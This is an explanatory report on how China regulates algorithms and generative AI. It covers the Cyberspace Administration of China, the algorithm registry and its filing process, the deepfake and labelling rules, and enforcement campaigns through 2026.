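# What China's rules on algorithms and generative AI reveal about state priorities

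## Who regulates AI in China, and through which rules?

China regulates artificial intelligence (AI) through binding national rules, each covering one type of use. The first took effect in March 2022 and covers recommendation algorithms, the software that picks what people see next in news, video and shopping apps. The second, from January 2023, covers synthetic media such as deepfakes. The third, from August 2023, covers chatbots and other generative AI that companies offer to the public. Companies whose services could sway public opinion must send details of their algorithms to the government, and public chatbots must pass tests before release. China has no single AI law like the one the European Union adopted in 2024.

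In regulating AI, the Chinese state has two aims that can conflict. A 2017 government plan set the goal of world leadership in AI by 2030, while the Chinese Communist Party treats control over public information as a matter of political stability. How the state balances these aims depends partly on which agency writes the rules.

### A regulator with two nameplates

The Communist Party directs the Chinese government, and the two share so many offices and personnel that scholars refer to them together as the Party-state. *Tracing the Roots of China's AI Regulations* (Sheehan, 2024) uses the term for the institutions of both. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the most important of these institutions for AI, is both a Party and a government body.

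The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) began in May 2011 as an internet office inside the State Council, China's cabinet, set up to clean up online content and supervise online news. In 2014 it merged with the staff office of a new Party group on cybersecurity chaired by Xi Jinping. According to *Behind the Facade of China's Cyber Super-Regulator* (2022), from Stanford University's DigiChina project, a State Council notice of March 2018 described the CAC as a single institution with two nameplates and placed it directly under the Party's Central Committee. It issues rules and fines under its state name, and under its Party name it is the office of the Central Cyberspace Affairs Commission, which Xi chairs. Its director in 2022, Zhuang Rongwen, was also a deputy head of the Party's propaganda department, and the CAC's website listed that post first.

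The arrangement has practical effects, as the ride-hailing company DiDi found out. In July 2021 the CAC opened a cybersecurity review of DiDi two days after the company had raised US$4.4 billion in New York, although the rules then in force did not clearly cover a foreign share sale. Eight days later the CAC proposed a change to the rules that would cover one. The review ended a year on with a fine of US$1.2 billion, and the CAC withheld the full decision on national security grounds. Companies can normally challenge a Chinese ministry in court. DigiChina located no such case against the central CAC, and a court held in 2019 that its counterpart in the city of Harbin was not a body open to lawsuits. (The Shanghai counterpart appears to have accepted the role of defendant a year later, so the law here is unsettled.)

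The CAC tends to draft AI rules alone and issue the final versions jointly with other agencies. It alone issued the drafts of the rules on recommendation algorithms and on "deep synthesis", the Chinese legal term for using algorithms to generate or alter text, images, sound or video. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology and the Ministry of Public Security co-signed the final versions of both, and the State Administration for Market Regulation, which polices competition and pricing, also co-signed the recommendation rules. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, interprets the co-signing as a way to win the other agencies' support and use their enforcement powers. The Ministry of Science and Technology, whose experts had produced early principles on AI ethics, co-signed neither set of rules. In *China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made*, Sheehan (2023)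 doubted that the CAC would keep its lead once regulation moved from online content to cars, finance and advanced research.

TC260, the national cybersecurity standards committee, writes the technical standards and safety frameworks that accompany the rules. It cannot fine anyone, but companies often learn from its documents what a vaguely worded duty means in practice.

### What each kind of document can compel

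English-language coverage often calls all of these texts "regulations", which hides large differences in force.

Laws rank highest, and only the National People's Congress and its Standing Committee can pass them. Three laws underpin AI regulation: the Cybersecurity Law of 2016, and the Data Security Law and Personal Information Protection Law of 2021. Laws can carry heavy penalties, and the CAC relied on these three to fine DiDi.

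The main AI rules are departmental rules, which rank below laws and State Council regulations. They bind companies, but under the Administrative Punishment Law the only penalties an agency can create through them are warnings, public criticism and limited fines. Harsher penalties need a basis in a law or State Council regulation. DigiChina notes that the exact status of the CAC's rules is uncertain, because departmental rules are supposed to come from State Council agencies and the CAC is formally a Party body. Companies have little to gain from challenging the rules on this ground. Two Chinese legal scholars, interviewed in China Daily's *AI governance calls for effective legislation* (2026), want the provisions on algorithm registration and security assessment moved to a higher legal rank to make them easier to enforce.

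National standards are either mandatory (GB) or recommended (GB/T). Mandatory standards, such as the one on labelling AI-generated content, are as binding as rules. Recommended standards carry no penalty of their own, but a regulator can enforce them in practice by using them as criteria for granting an approval.

Opinions, notices, ethical norms and frameworks rank below these and are not binding. The law firm MoFo puts TC260's practice guides in this group, describing them as practical advice on how to comply. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (Prabhakar, R S and colleagues, 2026) points out that voluntary guidance can explain a practice more fully than a binding law and still be ignored without penalty. In China, some of the most ambitious language about AI risk appears in documents of the lowest rank.

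### The main instruments, 2017 to 2026

For binding texts the table gives the date of entry into force, and for the others the date of release.

| Date | Instrument | What it is |
|---|---|---|
| July 2017 | New Generation AI Development Plan | State Council plan for AI leadership by 2030, with a rough timetable for regulation |
| September 2021 | Guiding Opinions on algorithm governance | Non-binding guidance from the CAC and eight other bodies |
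| 1 March 2022 | Provisions on recommendation algorithms | Departmental rule; created the algorithm registry |
| 10 January 2023 | Provisions on deep synthesis | Departmental rule on generated and altered media |
| 15 August 2023 | Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services | Departmental rule on generative AI offered to the public |
| September 2024 | AI Safety Governance Framework | Non-binding TC260 survey of AI risks; second version in September 2025 |
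| 1 September 2025 | Labelling measures, with standard GB 45438-2025 | Binding duty to mark AI-generated content |
| 1 January 2026 | Amended Cybersecurity Law | First provision on AI governance in a national law |
| May 2026 | Ethics-Safety Guidelines for AI Applications 1.0 | Non-binding TC260 guidance |
| July 2026 | Measures on AI ethics, AI agents and human-like AI | More detailed requirements for newer kinds of system |

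The amended Cybersecurity Law is the highest-ranking text on the list that deals with AI, and also one of the least demanding. In *China plans to revise Cybersecurity Law to address challenges imposed by AI* (Cao, 2025), a spokesman for the legislature presented the amendment as a response to new problems that AI creates online and a way to promote the technology's healthy development. *China's AI Governance Surge* (2026), a Smart AI Trends blog post, lists the law's AI topics as ethics rulemaking, risk assessment and infrastructure for training data. The AI article sets out what the government will support and supervise in these areas, but places no filing or testing duties on companies. Those duties still come from the departmental rules.

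The July 2026 measures, by contrast, were detailed. Zhao (2026), in *China's new AI rules*, sees them as a shift from broad principles towards operational requirements graded by risk. They also extended regulation to AI agents, which carry out tasks as well as producing text.

### Which services must file

In a filing (*beian* in Chinese), a company submits information to a regulator and receives a filing number. On paper, this is less demanding than applying for a licence. The CAC runs a separate, stricter filing process for public generative AI services that includes testing by the authorities.

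A service has to file if it has "public opinion properties or social mobilisation capabilities", meaning that it can shape what people think or move them to act. The CAC and the Ministry of Public Security used this phrase before the AI rules, in a 2018 rule on internet services. That rule listed services from forums and chat groups to short video and live streaming, plus any other service that gives the public a channel to speak or can mobilise people.

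The recommendation feed of a short-video app clearly meets the test. On the plain wording, a model that a steelmaker uses to spot cracks in its own plates should not, because the public never sees its output and nobody forms a political view from it. Many services are harder to classify. A bank's customer-service bot handles questions from millions of people, mostly about their cards, and a cautious company would probably file.

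The duty applies to any service that can influence public opinion, regardless of how capable the model is or what physical damage the system might do. A firm could train a very powerful model for use in its own laboratory without triggering the duty, while a simple news feed triggers it on the first day.

Companies that register an algorithm must also write a self-assessment of its *anquan*, a word that, as Sheehan notes, can mean either "security" or "safety". English speakers tend to use "safety" for accidents and malfunctions and "security" for attackers and threats to the state, but a Chinese drafter can cover both with one word. When Xi said in 2018 that AI must be *anquan*, reliable and controllable, officials could take the instruction to cover faulty software, leaked data, political dissent or all of them. Translating *anquan* as only one of the two English words removes this ambiguity.

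### How the rules get written

Sheehan tested whether Xi decides and the agencies carry out his decisions, as outsiders often assume. Sheehan broke the finished rules into terms and provisions, then looked for where each had first appeared in state media, scholarship and company publications.

Sheehan's model of this process, the policy funnel, has four layers. The first is a real-world change, such as a new product or a scandal. In the second, the Party's ideology and Xi's stated priorities define what sort of problem it is. In the third, scholars, journalists, think tanks and company lobbyists argue over what to do. In the fourth, the agencies fight over the draft and turn it into a rule. Proposals can move back and forth between the layers, and for the AI rules up to 2023, most of the policymaking happened in the last two.

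The rules on recommendation algorithms originated with the Party. In 2017 state media criticised Toutiao, a news app that used an algorithm instead of editors to choose stories, and the Party saw that it was losing its power to set the public agenda. The final text also protects the pay and rest of workers whose schedules are set by an algorithm. Those protections grew out of sociologists' research on food-delivery riders. In 2020 a magazine article based on that research described riders racing through traffic to meet computed deadlines. It went viral, and within a year the protections were in the rules. Companies had some influence too. Tencent, one of China's largest technology firms, popularised the term "deep synthesis" because "deepfakes" sounded sinister, and regulators adopted it.

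Sheehan's evidence is strongest on points like these, where a provision has a paper trail, and weaker on Xi's own role. Sheehan points out that state media have not credited Xi with directing the AI rules, as they do with other policies, and that the texts lack the uncompromising style of Xi's known interventions. But Xi chairs the commission whose office is the CAC, and as of 2022 DigiChina could find no report of that commission meeting. Because the system publishes so little, the lack of media credit is weaker evidence that Xi did not direct the rules. Sheehan still holds that Xi sets the overall direction and that nobody drafts a rule against Xi's known wishes. The account also describes a period when the subject was new and, in Sheehan's view, political interests were not yet fixed. AI has since become far more important to the Chinese state, and there may now be less room for argument.

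### The comprehensive law that has not arrived

In June 2023 the State Council announced that it would begin drafting an Artificial Intelligence Law that year. Sheehan expected a draft in late 2023 or 2024, followed by six to eighteen months of revision. The Cybersecurity Law had set a precedent by drawing together the narrow rules through which China had regulated the internet for years.

The timetable for an AI law slipped. Trivium China's *Still no timeline for an AI Law* (2025) reported that the bill had not moved up the State Council's list of priorities in May 2025. In March 2026, the legislature promised only to strengthen research on AI legislation, according to the state broadcaster's international channel (CGTN, 2026). The 2026 plan of the National People's Congress Standing Committee (全国人大常委会, 2026) lists 15 bills for continued review and 19 for a first reading, none of them an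 AI law. It lists the "healthy development" of AI further down, among projects for research and drafting that the committee will take up as circumstances allow. The State Council released its own plan in May (translated in China IP Law Update's *China State Council’s 2026 Legislative Work Plan*, 2026). In the preface, it promises to accelerate comprehensive AI legislation, but none of the 14 draft laws it schedules for submission is about AI.

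Some of the delay looks deliberate. The scholars in China Daily defend writing sector rules first and a general law once conditions are ripe, arguing that AI carries very different risks in different industries. They also want lawmakers to start by removing obstacles to AI development. The Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China’s AI Governance* (2026) calls this a "small-incision" approach, in which regulators issue a narrow rule for each new problem and rely on existing cybersecurity and data laws for the rest. A general law might take years, and agencies have less need for one when they can write a rule on human-like chatbots within months.

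Officials have nonetheless grown more insistent about passing an AI law. On 31 July 2026 a spokesman for the National Development and Reform Commission, the state's economic planning agency, said it would speed up work on the law, according to IT之家's *国家发改委：将加快《人工智能法》立法进程* (2026). On 3 November another official of the commission promised to accelerate "basic, comprehensive" AI legislation, according to Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026), which noted that China still had no unified national law on AI. The Standing Committee can take up bills outside its annual list when the Party leadership wants them, so a draft could appear at short notice.

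## What does the algorithm registry make companies disclose?

The algorithm registry grew out of a dispute over who edits the news. By 2016 Toutiao, which chose stories by algorithm, was the most popular news app in China. That December Zhang Yiming, the founder of its parent company ByteDance (which later created TikTok), told the business magazine *Caijing* that Toutiao was a neutral platform that should not teach its users values and did not need an editor-in-chief. The *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's flagship newspaper, responded the same month with an editorial arguing, without naming Toutiao, that an era of algorithms needed editors-in-chief even more.

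According to Sheehan, the pressure grew through 2017. On three consecutive days in September, the newspaper's website published attacks on recommendation algorithms. The writers complained that vulgar stories spread because software had replaced human editors, that personalised feeds shut readers in an "information cocoon" away from other views, and that Toutiao infringed copyright. In December the CAC's Beijing office summoned Toutiao's managers. Two days later the app dropped its social news channel and changed its default feed to "New Era", a channel named after one of Xi's slogans and filled with news that suited the Party. The CAC nevertheless ordered app stores in April 2018 to block downloads of Toutiao for three weeks. The broadcasting regulator also permanently banned ByteDance's joke-sharing app, and Zhang apologised publicly.

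Some of the complaints had little to do with ideology. Toutiao carried misleading medical advertisements, and in 2016 a student had died after a bogus treatment found through an advertisement on the search engine Baidu. Sheehan still thinks the main motive was control over what gets promoted. With newspapers and websites, the Party could always find the person who had decided to feature a story. Toutiao used an algorithm to choose stories, and every reader saw a different front page. One of the company's first concessions, a channel of Party news, fits this reading.

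The CAC first tried to address the problem in a broad 2019 rule on online content, in which it told platforms to promote "positive" information but did not define users' right to choose. In December 2020 the Party's Central Committee put recommendation algorithms on its list of subjects for legislation. The CAC published a draft in August 2021, and the final provisions took effect on 1 March 2022.

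### Political duties and consumer rights in one text

Article 6 of the *Internet Information Service Algorithmic Recommendation Management Provisions* (translated by Toner, Creemers and Webster, 2022) obliges companies to uphold "mainstream value orientations" and spread "positive energy". The provisions define neither phrase, so companies have to infer the meaning from the Party's current line. Article 11 requires companies to build in ways for staff to intervene manually, and to fill front pages, trending lists and pop-up windows with content that fits mainstream values. Article 13 limits news to state-approved outlets.

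Article 14 forbids companies from manipulating trending lists or search rankings to influence public opinion or escape supervision. Together, the two articles require a company to promote approved content on its trending list but forbid it from manipulating the list for its own purposes or a paying client's. Users gain some protection from hidden advertising and fake popularity, but not from political selection of content.

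Other duties address ordinary people's complaints about apps. Users can switch off recommendations or delete the tags an app has attached to them. If an algorithm has a major effect on their interests, the company must give them an explanation. Article 21 bans "unreasonably differentiated treatment" in prices based on a customer's habits, such as charging a loyal customer more than a new one for the same hotel room. The word "unreasonably" presumably leaves room for ordinary discounts. The rules also protect children and the elderly, and ban algorithms that lead users into addiction or overspending.

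| Duty | Article | Mainly serves | Has its own fine? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uphold mainstream values | 6 | Political control | No |
| Intervene by hand in trending lists and front pages | 11 | Political control | No |
| Carry news only from approved outlets | 13 | Political control | No |
| Do not manipulate rankings to sway opinion or evade supervision | 14 | Both | Yes |
| Explain the service and let users switch it off | 16, 17 | Public complaints | Yes |
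| Protect the pay and rest of workers | 20 | Public complaints | No |
| Do not set unreasonable prices by customer profile | 21 | Public complaints | No |
| File the algorithm | 24 | Both | Yes |

The fines run from 10,000 to 100,000 yuan (at most about US$14,000) and apply when a company refuses to correct a fault or the case is serious. These sums are trivial for a platform the size of Douyin, ByteDance's Chinese version of TikTok. Where the provisions set no fine, regulators have to rely on other laws and rules, which can be harsher, so the missing fines in the table don't reliably show what the state cares about.

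Changes to the draft are more revealing. The final text, which the market regulator co-signed, added a ban on anti-competitive uses of algorithms. It dropped the draft's ban on "discriminatory or biased" user tags but kept the protections for delivery workers.

Advisers involved in the drafting confirmed to Sheehan that the 2020 magazine article on delivery riders had prompted those protections. Meituan and Ele.me held 98% of a market that employed about six million riders, and both used algorithms to set delivery times and pay. In July 2021 seven agencies told the platforms to replace "the strictest algorithm" with a "moderate" one. Meituan later said in its public filing that its system calculated four delivery times and gave the rider the longest. The state was willing to fix the riders' grievance as long as they did not organise around it, and over the same period the police often detained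 riders who led strikes.

Riders may have gained little. Sheehan had only anecdotal evidence, but it suggested that their conditions were still gruelling. In November 2024, more than two and a half years after the provisions took effect, the same four agencies that signed them launched a campaign against familiar problems. TechNode's *Chinese authorities issue notice to regulate online platform algorithms* (2024) lists information cocoons, rigged trending topics, harm to delivery workers and higher prices for loyal customers. According to CGTN (2024), platforms now had to publish their rules for delivery times and routes and promptly handle riders' appeals over delays caused by accidents or bad weather. The campaign suggests that the 2022 provisions had not solved these problems.

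### One filing, step by step

The Chinese government has long kept registries of things such as construction projects, books and the colour of cars, and in 2019 the CAC created one for blockchain services. The legal scholar Liu Deliang proposed one for algorithms in 2016, after the student's death, arguing that otherwise nobody could tell whether Baidu had altered its search results for money. An expert whom the CAC consulted on the provisions pointed to New York City's directory of the algorithms its agencies use.

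A company that launches a trending list on a social media app must file, because the list can shape public opinion. Article 24 gives it ten working days from the start of the service to do so, so under the rule as written, the algorithm can already be running when the CAC first learns of it.

A company filing on the CAC's website must first complete a section about itself before it can go on, according to the law firm Han Kun (2023). It uploads its business licence, a signed commitment and a description of how it organises its work on algorithm security. It must also name a person responsible for the algorithm, with identity documents and proof of employment. This requirement partly solves the problem that Toutiao posed for the Party, because officials again have a named person to hold responsible, even when software chooses the stories.

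The company then gives details of the algorithm. In *What China's Algorithm Registry Reveals about AI Governance*, Sheehan and Du (2022) worked out much of this part from screenshots in the CAC's user manual. The company lists every dataset used to train the model, both open-source and self-built, and gives the source of each. It also states whether the algorithm takes in biometric data, such as faces or voices, or other personal information. Further pages, which the manual does not show, have headings such as "Algorithm Strategy" and "Algorithm Risk and Prevention Mechanism".

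The company then uploads a security self-assessment report, the most substantial document in the filing. Article 24 requires this report, while Article 27 separately requires the same companies to carry out a security assessment under other state rules. Sheehan thinks the CAC modelled the report on its 2018 requirements for such assessments, so the two probably overlap.

*Understanding the Role of Algorithm Registers in AI Governance Through Comparative Analysis* (Pi, Li and Singh, 2026) compares the report templates that the CAC provides for different kinds of algorithm. A company with a personalised feed has to explain how it manages the content in circulation and keeps it varied. A delivery platform can leave out both, but has to evaluate its algorithm's decisions. Both companies must cover risk reduction and users' rights.

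Finally, the company describes where in the app users encounter the algorithm, how many people use it each month, how they can control personalisation and how the app protects minors. The CAC then has 30 working days to issue a filing number or refuse one. Under Article 25, the CAC checks only whether the materials are complete. The company displays the number in its app, reports any change to the filed information within ten working days, and cancels the filing within 20 working days of closing the service.

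Pi and colleagues nevertheless describe the Chinese system as approval before market entry. That description fits poorly with the rules' filing deadline, which falls after launch. In practice, though, some app stores now refuse new apps that lack a filing number, so a company that relies on those stores needs the number before launch. Chatbots face a stricter filing, which 1,245 services had completed by 31 October 2026, according to the Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026).

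### What the public gets to see

The CAC published its first 30 entries in August 2022. One covers the "hot search" list on Weibo, a social media platform similar to X. Many Chinese users check the hot search list to see what the country is talking about. Its entry in the CAC's published list, *境内互联网信息服务算法备案清单（2022年8月）* (2022), consists of the algorithm's name, its category (ranking and selection), the company, the product, a filing number and one sentence on its purpose. According to that sentence, the algorithm selects popular content and ranks it using data on what users search for, discuss and share.

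A longer public description, which Sheehan and Du quote, comes close to a formula:

score = (search popularity + discussion popularity + dissemination popularity) × interaction rate coefficient

Sheehan and Du point out that an outsider could have guessed this formula. It doesn't specify how Weibo measures each kind of popularity or what determines the coefficient. Suppose a topic has popularity scores of 50, 30 and 20 and a coefficient of 1, for a total of 100. If Weibo halved the coefficient for that topic alone, the total would fall to 50 and the topic would move down the list, but the published description would still be accurate. Article 11 requires staff to intervene by hand, but the formula doesn't show where they do so. Tencent is more open about intervention in the entry for its news app, stating that the app ranks top stories "through intervention strategies" (通过干预策略).

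Some observers thought that the companies had handed over far more in private. The technology blog Interconnected's *So Which Algorithms Do the Chinese Regulators Have* inferred from the list that the CAC had gained access to the algorithms, including, in effect, TikTok's. Bloomberg Law's *Tech Giants Share Details of Prized Algorithms With Beijing* (2022) reported that the list contained no code and that it was unclear how much of their software the companies had shown officials. Sheehan and Du concluded from the manual and later reporting that the registry does not appear to give the government direct access to algorithms or code. Their evidence is better than the blog's because the blog relied on the public list alone.

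### The Chinese and British registers compared

Pi and colleagues compared the Chinese registry with Britain's Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, under which government bodies publish records of the algorithms they use. They read 17 Chinese and nine British official documents, from the rules to blank templates, and compared the systems' aims, legal basis, scope, required information and publication. They then counted the public entries.

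By November 2025 the Chinese registry held 5,822 entries from 3,787 entities, 76% of which had filed only one algorithm. Tencent had the most with 33, followed by ByteDance with 23 and Baidu with 19. DeepSeek had two. The first appeared in a batch published in June 2024, so the company was publicly listed, among many others, seven months before its model drew worldwide attention in January 2025.

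By the paper's count, generative AI accounted for nearly 88% of all entries, with 67.3% for services offered to users and a further 20% for firms that supply the technology to other businesses. In the first list, 17 of the 30 algorithms were for personalised feeds and only two generated content. The balance shifted from mid-2023, after the deepfake rules extended the registry, which was designed for news feeds, to synthetic media.

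The totals are an imperfect measure of the industry because several local governments subsidize companies that complete a filing. Shenzhen has offered up to 1 million yuan per algorithm, ten times the maximum fine for failing to file. Some companies may therefore have filed unimportant algorithms.

Britain's register is much smaller than China's, with about eighty records by 2025, but each record contains much more. Since February 2024, central government departments have had to publish each tool's purpose, data, model and risks on a searchable website. The CAC releases its entries as Word documents that researchers have to download and compile. But nobody checks the British records, and a department that publishes nothing faces no penalty. In 2022, two police forces published a record for a tool that grades the risk of domestic abuse. They listed 46 risk factors and promised an impact assessment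 before deployment. By 2025 they had not added the assessment or updated the record, and Pi and colleagues learned from another source that the project was on hold.

Another difference is that British records let citizens examine their government, at least in principle, while the Chinese registry lets the government examine companies. Sheehan similarly argues that the Chinese rules as a whole give citizens meaningful protection from companies but none from the Party-state. Someone in Shanghai can look up the algorithm that recommends videos, but the registry has no entries for algorithms the police use.

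### How much a regulator can learn from a form

The filings are most useful for showing the CAC which companies run influential algorithms, what data those algorithms train on, how many people they reach and whom to call when something goes wrong. In Sheehan and Du's view, officials were unaware of the gaps in their own knowledge before the registry. A list of training datasets can also prompt officials to ask follow-up questions, such as why a shopping app collects facial data.

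A form reveals much less about how an algorithm behaves. A modern recommendation system learns from its users' clicks, and its developers often cannot explain why it showed one video and not another. A written description can set out the system's goal and inputs, but not what it will recommend. To find out whether a feed promotes extreme diets to teenagers, officials would have to test it with trial accounts or study records of what it recommended. Similarly, Meituan's statement that it picks the longest of four delivery times for riders means little if all four are too short, and only the delivery records would show whether they are.

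The company also writes the self-assessment, so the assessment's value depends on whether anyone checks it. Pi and colleagues could not observe how officials verify filings or whether they have the staff to do so. The *Wall Street Journal* reported that ByteDance employees at one meeting had to use metaphors and simplified language because the CAC's officials understood so little of the technical detail. The meeting took place during or before the registry's first year, and the CAC has handled thousands of filings since.

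Article 28 also lets regulators carry out their own security assessments and requires companies to keep network records and provide technical help and data. The CAC can cancel a filing if the company used false information to obtain its number. The Standard's *China launches campaign to enhance governance over algorithm issues* reports that in the 2024 campaign, companies examined their own algorithms until the end of December, and outside checks of their results followed in January 2025.

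## What are the deepfake and labelling rules meant to prevent?

China's rules on deepfakes and labelling are meant to prevent fraud, the misuse of people's faces and voices, anonymous publishing, and content the Party objects to. The algorithm registry shows officials which company runs an algorithm. Under the synthetic media rules, officials can also trace an individual video to the company whose tool made it and, through that company, to a user with a verified identity.

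### How "deepfakes" became "deep synthesis"

The word "deepfake" comes from the username of a Reddit user who, in late 2017, put female celebrities' faces onto performers in pornographic films. China had its own scandal in February 2019, when a user called "Face Change Bro" uploaded a clip from a 1994 television drama with one actress's face swapped for another's. According to Sheehan, the clip went viral, and its maker removed it within two days and apologised. In April, a subcommittee of the national legislature announced an amendment to the civil code that banned using technology to fake a person's likeness, and said that "some ministries" had raised the problem.

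That August, a face-swapping app called Zao became the most downloaded app in Apple's Chinese store within days, and critics warned about privacy and misinformation. In November, the CAC and two other agencies issued rules on online audio and video. The Cyberspace Administration of China (2019) explained in a Q&A that people who used new technology to make recordings that were not genuine had to label them, and that nobody could use it to make fake news. Platforms had to detect fakes and correct rumours. Official concern had widened in nine months from the use of an actress's face to false news. Sheehan thinks the CAC probably rushed these rules out because of Zao, and they did not make clear which apps they covered or how companies should label content.

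Tencent, which owns games, a film studio and a streaming service, had reason to fear that stricter rules would follow. In May 2020 its in-house think tank argued in a report that "deepfake" was an unscientific name that stigmatised a useful technology. It proposed "deep synthesis" instead, a term that had never appeared in Chinese state media. The think tank listed uses in entertainment, education and healthcare, acknowledged the risks of fraud and election interference, and asked governments not to rush. The Party's Central Committee still wrote "deepfakes" when it called for legislation that December, but the CAC's draft of January 2022 used Tencent's term.

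Sheehan could not establish how the term "deep synthesis" got into the draft, but suspects that Tencent's report partly backfired. Regulators had been thinking mainly about face swaps. Tencent described many other kinds of generated media to show how useful the technology was, and the CAC's definition ended up covering those too, including text and image enhancement. The CAC may have planned a broad rule anyway. The final provisions, signed five days before OpenAI released ChatGPT, already applied to chatbots.

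### What the 2022 provisions require

The *Provisions on the Administration of Deep Synthesis Internet Information Services* (2022), available in English in AGORA's online archive of AI laws, date from 25 November 2022 and took effect the following January. They divide companies into service providers and technical supporters. If an audiobook app licenses a voice-cloning model from another firm, the app is the provider and the firm is the supporter. The app has to verify users, review content and attach labels. Both companies have to manage training data, check their algorithms regularly and file with the registry.

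Article 14 protects people's likeness by requiring a company that offers tools for editing faces or voices to prompt its users to notify the person depicted and get that person's separate consent. The protection is limited because the provisions do not require the company to see proof of consent. A user could presumably click past the message, and the person depicted would then have to rely on the civil code. Article 15 also requires a security assessment for face and voice tools, which the company may carry out itself.

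To prevent fraud, Article 7 of the provisions requires providers to have a system against telecom fraud, and Article 17 requires a conspicuous label on content that might confuse or mislead the public, such as cloned voices, swapped faces and text that imitates a human writer. Article 18 bans anyone from removing or hiding the labels. Labels work best against casual deception, because a criminal who clones a voice to ask a grandmother for money will look for a tool that adds no label, and the call never passes through a platform that could add one.

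Article 9 makes users traceable by requiring providers to verify each user's real identity, for example through a mobile number or identity card, and to stop unverified users from publishing. Providers must also keep logs. These duties help the police find swindlers, but they work equally well for finding someone who mocks an official.

The provisions on political control have the broadest wording. Article 4 requires "the correct political direction", and Article 6 bans content that harms the nation's image. Article 6 also forbids companies and users from making or spreading fake news, without defining it. Providers must review both what users type in and what the system produces, keep a database of features that identify illegal and "negative" content, and report what they find to the authorities. Article 11 requires them to refute any false information they discover. Labelling content honestly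 is no defence under these articles, so officials could treat even a clearly marked AI parody of a national leader, which deceives nobody, as harming the nation's image.

The provisions set no fines of their own. Under Article 22, regulators apply other laws, and the police handle violations that breach public security rules or amount to a crime.

### Visible labels and hidden ones

The 2022 provisions required labels but gave little detail about their form. The labelling measures, in force since 1 September 2025, specify it. The CAC issued them with the industry ministry, the police ministry and the broadcasting regulator, as the news-media standards body IPTC noted. AGORA's English text of the *Measures for Labeling of AI-Generated Synthetic Content* (2025) distinguishes explicit labels, which people can see or hear, from implicit labels, which are stored in the file's data.

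An explicit label can be a line of text, a spoken notice or a pattern of sounds, depending on the medium. A video needs one on its opening screen or near the player. The accompanying mandatory standard, the State Administration for Market Regulation's *Labeling method for content generated by artificial intelligence* (2025), includes sample labels for companies to follow.

The implicit label goes into the file's metadata, the descriptive information stored with it. The label must identify the content as synthetic and include the provider's name or code and a reference number for the content. The measures encourage but do not require digital watermarks, which are embedded in the picture or sound itself.

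Article 9 of the measures allows a provider to supply a file without a visible label if a user asks for one, an exception that matters for film studios and advertisers. The service agreement must make clear that the user now has the duty to label. The provider must also log who received the file and keep that record for at least six months, so the state still has a means of finding the user. Under Article 12, companies must also share labelling information to help prevent and fight related crimes.

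### One video, from prompt to post

Suppose a man asks a Chinese video app for a ten-second clip of a flooded subway station. The app has already verified his phone number. It checks his request and the finished clip for banned content, and stores a log. It labels the clip's opening frame as AI-generated and writes its provider code and a reference number into the metadata. If he downloads the clip, the saved file must still carry the visible label.

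He now uploads the clip to a short-video platform. The measures require him to declare that AI made it, and require the platform to check for itself. What the platform tells viewers depends on what it finds:

- If the metadata identifies the clip as synthetic, the platform tells viewers that it is.
- If the metadata has no such label but the man declares the clip, the platform says that it may be synthetic.
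- If he declares nothing but the platform detects a visible label or other traces of AI, it marks the clip as suspected synthetic content.

In all three cases the platform adds its own name or code and a new reference number to the metadata. The required fields do not include the man's name. But an official who finds the clip spreading as real news can identify the company from the metadata and ask which account made the item with that number, and the account is linked to a verified phone number. Article 21 of the 2022 provisions obliges companies to give inspectors technical and data support, so on paper officials can trace the clip to the man.

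The chain is also easy to break. Recording the clip off a screen produces a new file without the original metadata, and someone running an open-source model at home can skip the label. The platform then depends on its detection software, which can miss good fakes and flag genuine footage. But the uploader's account is still verified, so officials may be able to find the person who posted the clip even if they can't identify the tool that made it.

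### Who gets punished

Regulators began enforcing the labelling measures within three months of their taking effect. In November 2025 they summoned the operators of a batch of mobile apps, set deadlines for corrections, and removed or shut down apps, according to MLex's *China moves against mobile apps over lapses in AI-content labeling rules* (2025).

In the best-known case, the CAC announced action on 28 April 2026 against three ByteDance products: the video editor Jianying, known abroad as CapCut; Maoxiang, an app for creating AI characters; and Jimeng AI, an image and video generator. *China regulator flags AI labeling failures at ByteDance apps* (Jiang, 2026) reports that the CAC found violations of the Cybersecurity Law and of the rules on generative AI and labelling. Local offices summoned the operators, ordered corrections, issued warnings and penalised the staff responsible. Chen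 and Cash reported for Reuters that the CAC gave no details of the penalties, and neither report mentions a fine.

The CAC ordered a much smaller company in Sichuan to take its mini-program offline. The program, a small app inside WeChat, offered AI chat and image generation. In a notice of 15 September 2026, the CAC said that the program had no visible labels, no metadata labels and no labels on exported files, and that the company had not met the requirement for a security assessment. HexCode (2026), in *Key Takeaways from the CAC’s Latest Enforcement Cases*, concludes that companies should check the files that users export as well as what appears on screen. Because the Sichuan company had also skipped the assessment, the contrast with ByteDance is not clear evidence of leniency towards a national champion.

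Most of those penalised are account holders. The table combines figures from TechNode (2026) for February, CAC notices on the first phase of its AI campaign and on staged short videos, and Xinhua's *China cracks down on AI misuse* (2026) for the campaign's second phase.

| Campaign in 2026 | Accounts | Items removed | Sites, apps and other AI products |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unlabelled AI content, February | 13,421 | over 543,000 | not given |
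| AI misuse, first phase, from April to early July | over 26,000 | over 6 million | over 14,000 |
| Unlabelled staged videos, May to July | over 21,000 | over 241,000 | not given |
| AI misuse, second phase, to 2 September | over 49,000 | over 5.61 million | over 2,400 |

These totals don't measure how well companies comply with the labelling rules, because the first phase of the AI campaign also covered models that had not completed their filings, weak content filters and data poisoning (the planting of false material for AI systems to learn from). The second phase was mainly about content. The CAC's examples in Xinhua's *中央网信办深入开展“清朗·整治AI应用乱象”专项行动第二阶段工作* (2026) include invented disaster footage, face swaps that showed public figures kissing or dancing, and violent cartoons aimed at children. They also include AI remakes of classic novels such as *Journey to the West* that changed the heroes'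 characters. Viewers are unlikely to mistake these remakes for the originals, so the complaint about them is about taste and cultural values.

The police also pursue fakes that harm businesses. In August 2026 the Ministry of Public Security publicised 14 cases from a crackdown on online rumours targeting companies. According to Xinhua's *China highlights AI-related content in crackdown on online rumors targeting businesses* (2026), a man in Henan posted an AI-made car crash on Douyin, and another in Guangxi faked a crash involving a branded vehicle and the head of a company. A third man falsely claimed that a carmaker's genuine stunt video was AI-generated. Most of the people in the 14 cases received administrative penalties, and one faced criminal charges. Xinhua does not explain how the police found the people involved, so the cases are not evidence that metadata tracing works.

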